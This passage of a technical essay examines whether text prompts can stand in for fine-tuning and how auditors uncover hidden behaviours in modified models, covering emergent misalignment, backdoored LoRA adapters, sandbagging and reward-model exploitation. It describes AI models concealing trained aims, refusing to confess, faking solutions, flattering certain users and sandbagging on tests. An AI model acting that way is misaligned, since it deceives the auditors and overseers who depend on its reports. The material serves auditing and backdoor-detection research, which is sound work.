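Four months later, the same researchers published a seemingly opposite result. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if the prefix is long enough. Each prefix vector stores a location and the function's value there. The head averages these values, giving the most weight to the locations nearest the input, so the prefix works like a lookup table. A sequence of ordinary tokens could encode each vector, so the result may extend to text.

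The table can be enormous. For an error of ε on a sphere of dimension m, the bound on the prefix's length grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). The proof requires m to be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. Petrov and colleagues note that a tighter bound may exist.

The two results are compatible because the second relies on specially chosen weights. It uses a head that only reads the prefix, and Petrov and colleagues think training on real data is highly unlikely to produce its full construction for sequences. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, but that transformer is also specially constructed. Someone looking for an equivalent prompt has to work with the base model that was modified.

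Special weights are unnecessary if the prompt doesn't have to be text. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a soft prompt can make even a random, untrained attention layer approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. They calculate the soft prompt by solving systems of linear equations, and the solutions need not match the embeddings of real tokens. Their input is also a single vector, so the prompt doesn't have to change any proportions among content tokens. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, showed how to construct, for a given single layer, datasets that the layer cannot memorise with a soft prompt of any length.

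*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. A short prompt's average influence on the answer fades as the answer gets longer, because the prompt makes up a shrinking part of what the model attends to. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. A weight update or a steering vector isn't diluted in this way, since it acts directly at every token. The theorems don't establish at what length these effects become noticeable in a real model.

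### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains the limits of prompting without reference to attention. In their account, training on many tasks turns a model into a predictor that infers the current task. A prompt is evidence about that task, so it can pick out a task the model already knows, while a weight update can also change which tasks the model knows.

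They tested this with sequences of coin flips. During pretraining, each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was a random number between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for such coins gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The first target, a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, was one of the coins from pretraining, so a long enough prompt should select it. A prompt of eight flips with one head gives a prediction of 2/10, but one more head raises it to 3/11, or 27%. After 98 flips with 19 heads, the prediction is also 20%, and one more head raises it only to 21%. Genewein and colleagues checked every possible six-flip prompt and found that none was optimal, while a soft prompt of the same length was.

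The second target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with one chosen at random for each sequence. After ten heads in a row, the optimal predictor for this mixture gives heads a probability of 80%, while the original predictor gives 11/12, or 92%. Adding flips to the prompt concentrates the predictor's distribution over the coin's probability of heads around one value, but this task needs a distribution split between two. No prompt of flips or trained vectors reached the optimum, and lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors didn't help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both succeeded.

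A narrow fine-tune could have the same structure. Suppose the training data come from two characters, one cheerful and one gloomy, and each conversation features only one of them. Examples from both might produce a character in between. But a language model can also use descriptions, so someone could tell it to pick one of the two and stick with it. The coin predictor can't take such an instruction, so the experiment applies better to prompts built from examples than to written rules.

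It is also hard to tell which tasks a large model already knows, because, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a list of the tasks in its pretraining data. Explaining a prompt's failure by saying the task was new is therefore circular unless there is independent evidence that it was.

### Content with no short statement

Some modifications contain too much information for a short text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 100-token prompt can carry at most about 1,560 bits. A 35-megabyte LoRA adapter for GPT-3 contains 280 million bits, as many as 18 million tokens could hold. This comparison exaggerates the gap because many different adapters produce the same behaviour, but there are still far more possible adapters than short prompts. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of counting to prove that, for any model, some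 long answers have no short prompt that makes them likely.

Counting also gives a minimum length for a prompt that has to convey facts. If a fine-tune teaches a model which of ten foods each of 1,000 invented people likes, with the foods assigned at random, the list contains about 3,300 bits of information. No prompt shorter than 213 tokens could distinguish all the possible lists. A readable prompt would be much longer but would still fit easily into a modern context window, so an equivalent prompt is possible as long as the base model can find the right entry.

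A skill can be easy to describe but hard to transfer. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, after a weight edit that stopped its reasoning from looping. In one task, the model gets the map coordinates of an observer and a landmark and has to say whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In the other, StepGame, it has to combine statements about where several people stand. The method for each task can be explained in a few sentences.

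| Modification | Observer task | StepGame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Method in the prompt | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Method and two worked examples in the prompt | 7.8% | 32.7% |
| Rank-one LoRA adapter trained on worked solutions | 100% | 98.8% |

The prompts failed partly because many answers didn't contain a label that the scoring program could read. On the observer task, this happened in about three quarters of the answers when the prompt included worked examples. A better prompt might fix that, and a larger model might follow the same instructions without trouble. But the experiment shows that a rank-one update can teach a model to follow a procedure even when plainly stating the procedure in a prompt does not.

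The adapter also had a side effect that its training data didn't specify. Before training, the model identified which of two points was closer to a third with 94% accuracy. Afterwards, it treated these questions as StepGame problems and got almost all of them wrong. A prompt that taught the spatial method perfectly would not be equivalent to this adapter unless it also made the model fail the distance questions. Someone would have to discover this side effect before they could describe it in a prompt.

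Strength is also hard to specify in words. A steering vector's strength can take any value, whereas an instruction is limited to words such as "slightly" or "always". In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the strength together with the vector's direction instead of setting it by hand. They compare several methods on AxBench, and also report how well Qwen2.5-32B solved school maths problems while each method was making it mention an unrelated concept. Without any of these methods, it solved 97%.

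| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B | Maths, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 93.4% |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 6.9% |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 79.2% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – | – |
| Average difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |

LoReFT is the only method here that Bao and colleagues class as fine-tuning, although it trains a low-rank change to activations rather than weights. It does about as well as a prompt on the smallest model and worse on the next one. So text isn't at a general disadvantage on this kind of task, where the model has to mention a concept, which is easy to ask for in words.

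On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt and the vector applied to all tokens have similar scores on AxBench, the main measure, but the vector nearly destroys the model's ability to do arithmetic. The instruction "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" describes the purpose of such a vector but not its largest effect on maths questions. Prompting was also the easiest method to override when Bao and colleagues added user requests designed to suppress the concept. A text equivalent to the vector would have to resist a later instruction about as well as the vector does.

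### Training data that don't mention the trait

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, the effect behind the number lists used to test SALVE. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes picks up the preference in its teacher's system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the student may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

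A short prompt can express this change, because the teacher produced the data from one, and SALVE recovered close substitutes for it. The trait is still hard to infer by reading the data.

The student doesn't always inherit the trait. The original animal prompts made Qwen name the right animal almost every time, so they would be far too strong to match a student with only a mild preference. If the effect comes from LoRA, as the title of the 2026 paper states, training on the same numbers could give the trait to one student and not to another. No text derived from the numbers alone could then be equivalent to both students.

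Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The instruction "be malicious" seems closer to the resulting behaviour than "write insecure code", which describes the training data.

Inoculation prompting tests this indirectly. It states the unwanted trait in the prompt during training so that the model shows less of it once the prompt is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models didn't show the broad misbehaviour when they had no system prompt, or one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

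A plausible explanation is that the prompt already accounts for much of what is unusual in the data. If M(y | p, x) matched the training answers exactly, the average gradient would be zero, so training would not push the weights in any direction. If so, inoculation is a rough test of whether a text covers what a model would learn from a dataset. The better the text covers it, the less training should change the model's behavior once the text is removed.

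But the models had still learned the trait. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, while "You write insecure code" and even prompts about writing secure code did so to some degree. The training had apparently tied the behaviour to a certain kind of context, much as a backdoor ties it to a trigger.

These tests prompted models that had already trained on insecure code, so they show that a few words can bring out the behaviour in those models, but not that the same words would produce it in an unmodified one. A direct test would give "You are evil" to the unmodified model and compare its answers, question by question, with those of a model fine-tuned on insecure code without inoculation. Prompts can make ordinary models act maliciously, as Heyman and Vandeputte found. But it is still unknown whether any short prompt reproduces the fine-tuned model's mixture of normal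 and malicious answers, since a blunt instruction could easily produce too many malicious ones.

### What a failed search proves

A prompt that works may exist but be too hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, provided the prompt's length grows no faster than a fixed power of the answers' length, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a prompt for the task exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding a prompt can therefore be as hard as solving the puzzle, even though a proposed prompt is easy to test. The proof works even for a task with one question and one answer.

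That is a worst-case result, and SALVE's success on the number lists shows that some searches work well. Still, the result means that a failed search is weak evidence that no prompt exists. Trying every prompt would settle the question, but this is feasible only in tiny cases. Genewein and colleagues had only 2⁶ = 64 prompts of six coin flips to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁸ prompts of the same length.

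Even when a search succeeds, the prompt it finds may fit the tested questions but fail on others. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to rule this out grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their bound requires about 890,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the prompt's success rate on new questions is within 10 percentage points of its rate on the examples. Far fewer will often be enough in practice, because the guarantee has to cover every possible prompt of that length and every possible model.

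Training a soft prompt is a more practical check. Every text is a soft prompt, because its token embeddings are vectors, so the best soft prompt of a given length fits the examples at least as well as any text of that length. Soft prompts are also easier to optimise than text. If a long soft prompt, trained from several starting points, can't make the base model behave like the modified one, better wording is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, a text that works might exist, but the vectors may have an effect that no sequence of tokens can produce.

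## Auditing a modified model with recovered text

An auditor often has to judge a model that somebody else modified, without a reliable account of the changes. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, point out that public repositories of LoRA adapters rarely hold the original training data, and that thousands of people may download a single harmful adapter. Recovered text can help even if it is not an equivalent prompt, because an auditor can use a partly correct description to decide what to test.

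### How AuditBench measures an audit

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for auditing tools. The researchers trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and some hide messages about AI welfare in their answers when the context suggests they are generating training data. The researchers taught each behaviour either with example conversations that show it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They combined each method with a weaker or a stronger form of training not to confess, which gives 14 × 4 = 56 models.

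An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model. It can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and the researchers add one further tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any matches the true behaviour. The success rate is an average over 16 runs per model.

This scoring is lenient because a list with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a full success, although a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. An agent might also list common behaviours, such as flattery, without any evidence. Running the agent on the unmodified model and comparing its guesses with the same 14 behaviours would show how often that happens.

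### Readers compared with ordinary prompting

Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. With an Activation Oracle, the best earlier white-box tool (one that uses the model's internals), it succeeded in 44%. When questioned directly, without the agent, the adapter described the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

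The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues report a higher score for a tool that needs no access to the model's internals.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
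| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. For the versions in the table, a second model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the three tools scored no better than ordinary chat.

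Text completion did so well mainly because of the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. This is plausibly because these models have learned to write text that describes their own behaviour, much as a recitation adapter has learned its document. Models trained on example conversations have no such text to repeat. For those models, with the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

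Evidence of a behaviour doesn't always lead the agent to the right answer. For a model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems, sparse autoencoders found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. For a model that becomes more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent read summaries that described this directly but concluded that the model was sycophantic. The agent that received honesty-steered answers followed false leads because the steering made models falsely report misbehaviour.

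The most detailed AuditBench figures for LoRAcles come from *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), the model card for a version that reads Qwen3-14B adapters. This version gave six answers about each of the 56 models. On average, 56.0% of the answers were right, and at least one was right for 78.6% of the models. No agent took part, so neither figure is comparable with the 59%. All six answers were wrong for 12 models, far more than would be expected if every answer had the same 56% chance of being right. More attempts would therefore probably not have helped much with those models.

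The wording of the correct answer also affects such scores. The model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* warns that judging against loose paraphrases of the benchmark's descriptions inflates scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5. An early version of the reader it describes peaked at 48.2% when judged against the original descriptions.

### Harder cases

Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapters on models less similar to those in the training set. One is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The copy has 52 odd habits, all serving the aim of a high score. Across 100 questions, the introspection adapter reported 16 of the habits but never the aim. Without the adapter, the model reported two habits. An auditor could use the 16 reports to write a prompt for those habits, but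 that prompt would not predict the other 36.

Two more models came from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging reliably. The adapter's answers described some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time for these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. The descriptions usually got the circumstances wrong, as with the false password rule.

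A single claim of this kind is weak evidence of sandbagging. A sandbagging model is about twice as likely to make the claim as one that doesn't sandbag (33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1). If one model in 20 sandbags, the claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to about 10%. An auditor learns more by collecting many answers and comparing the rate of such claims with the rate in models known not to sandbag.

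The training data for the nine models that answer encrypted harmful requests look harmless or are encrypted, so a company that offers fine-tuning could inspect the data and find nothing wrong. Shenoy and colleagues collected 100 self-reports from each model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced them to a ranked list of five behaviours. In 57.8% of attempts, the list included willingness to comply with harmful requests. Because the reports never mention encryption, an auditor might test this finding with ordinary harmful requests, see the model refuse them, and dismiss a correct report as a false alarm.

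### Finding the aim behind the habits

Natural language autoencoders have the opposite strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden aim as the Llama model. The developers of this version had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. The agent succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in the reward model.

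In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying cause in 12% of runs. Agents that used conversation alone or sparse autoencoders essentially never found it. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

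A 12% success rate could still be useful if the auditor can do many runs. Ten independent runs would find the cause at least once about 72% of the time, although somebody would still have to recognise the right report among the ten. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that solved this auditing game in 13% of runs. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. That agent used a different model and different tools, so we can't tell from the 12% and 13% rates which is better.

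The result also depends on which layer the autoencoder reads. Text from one trained on activations just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases, while text from those trained on activations two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the idea connecting them. An auditor who reads only one layer could therefore miss the aim behind the habits.

Access to the right data was more useful than the autoencoder. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with data from every training stage did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

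Activation readers may also add little when the evidence is already in the conversation. In a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers introduced CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviours and tests which prompt changes remove them. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the results of these tests no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### Testing a description by what it leaves unexplained

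The following procedure is inferred from these results and those on equivalent prompts, and no published audit appears to have used it. It treats recovered text as a hypothesis and requires access to both the base and modified models.

1. Collect descriptions from several readers. Run the same readers on the base model and on an unrelated adapter, and give little weight to claims that appear there too.
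2. Test each remaining claim on the modified model. Use some inputs on which the claim predicts unusual behaviour and some similar ones on which it doesn't, and compare the answers with the base model's.
3. Rewrite the claims that hold up as an instruction p, and put it in the base model's prompt.
4. For each of many new inputs x, sample answers y from the modified model and calculate the remaining difference, r(x) = average of [ln M'(y | x) − ln M(y | p, x)].
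5. Read both models' answers to the inputs with the largest r(x). Turn any pattern into a new claim, and return to step 2 with new inputs.

r(x) estimates the KL divergence for one input. In the earlier example, an adapter makes a model write like a lawyer and refuse refunds, but the reader reports only the legal style. One in ten customer messages is a refund request.

| Input | Share of inputs | KL to base model (nats) | KL to prompted base model (nats) |
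|---|---|---|---|
| Other messages | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Refund requests | 10% | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Mean | | 0.70 | 0.285 |

The description closes about 59% of the average gap, but the match is uneven. Used as a prompt, it works well on nine messages out of ten and hardly at all on refund requests, which account for 84% of the remaining gap. An auditor who reads the worst-matched answers would find the refusals quickly, although no reader mentioned them.

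A large remaining difference may come from an undiscovered behaviour or from the base model's inability to follow a correct instruction, as with the inventory habit in ALFWorld. Step 2 therefore tests the claim on the modified model before anyone relies on the prompt. Unreadable strings can also reproduce a behaviour, so a small remaining difference doesn't prove that the description is right.

The measure can also miss behaviour that the prompt adds. It uses only answers from the modified model, so the average barely changes if the prompt makes the base model refuse a few harmless requests. The auditor should also sample answers from the prompted base model and check whether the modified model would plausibly give them.

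### Why a small average can hide a rare trigger

Suppose the modified model differs from the original on one input in 10,000, by a very large 20 nats. This adds 20 / 10,000 = 0.002 nats to the average, far too little to notice beside the 0.285 nats in the example.

Looking at the largest differences instead of the average helps only if the test inputs include the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. An auditor would need to test about 30,000 inputs without finding a trigger to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. That conclusion would cover only inputs like those tested, so it wouldn't rule out a secret code as the trigger.

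Triggers that depend on meaning are easier to reach, because the auditor can vary the user's profession, employer, language and purpose. The modified model can also help write the test inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues had the models that flatter Anthropic researchers write user messages, and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent could sample these messages, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had the weaker training against confession. Ordinary chat rarely revealed the behaviour. Sampling user messages is therefore worth adding to step 4, although there is no evidence that it would reveal an arbitrary code.

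### When a reader reports nothing harmful

Suppose one in ten of the models an auditor examines has a hidden harmful behaviour, and a tool identifies it 59% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool reports nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to 4.4%. With a success rate of 22.2%, the average on the hardest AuditBench models, the probability falls only to 8.0%.

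Real readers are less reliable than this. An introspection adapter tends to report some behaviour even when there is none, so when it misses a problem, it usually reports something harmless or irrelevant. Readers can also miss a whole class of changes. According to *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, another of ceselder's model cards, that version described 72.8% of the AuditBench models correctly at least once but failed to detect a model with emergent misalignment, as did every other LoRAcle trained with similar methods. A report that mentions nothing harmful is therefore almost no evidence that a model is safe from that kind of change.

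The success rates may be too optimistic because AuditBench models are narrow fine-tunes with one deliberately added behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make them easier to audit.

### Detecting a problem without describing it

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues screen adapters for backdoors using only their weights, so they don't have to guess the trigger. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they calculate five numbers from the adapter's update: its largest singular value, its overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread (their entropy), and how extreme the largest entries are. A simple classifier turns these 20 numbers into a score.

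A backdoor tends to concentrate the update in a few directions. If an update has singular values of 10 and 1, the largest makes up 10/11, or 91%, of their sum, and the entropy is 0.30. If the two singular values are equal, each makes up 50% and the entropy is 0.69.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. All three classifiers correctly labeled 50 new adapters of each kind. But the backdoors used only two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in training and testing. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 clean adapters. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector, and deliberate evasion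 could undermine readers as well.

*Weight Oracles* suggests that a reader may struggle with unfamiliar backdoors. Its reader learned statistical signs of backdoors in small models and did worse on a type that used a different mechanism. There, it scored the backdoored model above the clean one in about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can recognise the subject area of an adapter's training data, even when the classifier wasn't trained on that dataset. The signal was stronger in activations and generated answers than in statistics of the weights. An auditor could use this to check a developer's claim that an adapter is for, say, medical notes. However, the experiments used only one base model, and an adapter trained on the claimed subject could still behave harmfully within it.

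These tools can screen many adapters with little compute and help an auditor decide which to examine closely. But a positive result doesn't identify an instruction to test or a behaviour to look for. Han and colleagues recommend using weight-based methods as aids to analysis, not as final judgements of an adapter's intent or safety.

### Verified training records

If the developer cooperates from the start, an auditor can check how the model was trained instead of inferring it afterwards. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. At each training step, the company records a hash of the data, settings and resulting weights, and it regularly saves the complete training state. The company seals these records before the auditor picks random steps to check, so it can't alter them after learning which steps were chosen. The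 auditor then repeats the computation for those steps from the nearest saved state and compares the results with the records.

The chance of catching a false record depends on how many there are. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them, it is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. In practice it can be higher, because repeating a step often means repeating several earlier ones too.

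In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor accepted seven randomly chosen steps and rejected the eighth, whose record falsely stated that the weights hadn't changed. Recording the steps and making training exactly repeatable increased training time by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor needs matching hardware and software, and access to the data and saved states. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes AFTUNE, a related system for proprietary models that also covers LoRA fine-tuning.

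A verified record can show what data went into the checked steps, which no reader can do reliably, but it doesn't show that the data are harmless. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the client has declared. Such a record would also reveal little about the encrypted requests, because the training would have followed the agreed procedure on data that looked innocent. The introspection adapter, however, found a sign of harm in seven of those nine models. An adapter downloaded from a stranger usually has no sealed record to check, so the auditor has to rely on the weights and the model's behaviour.
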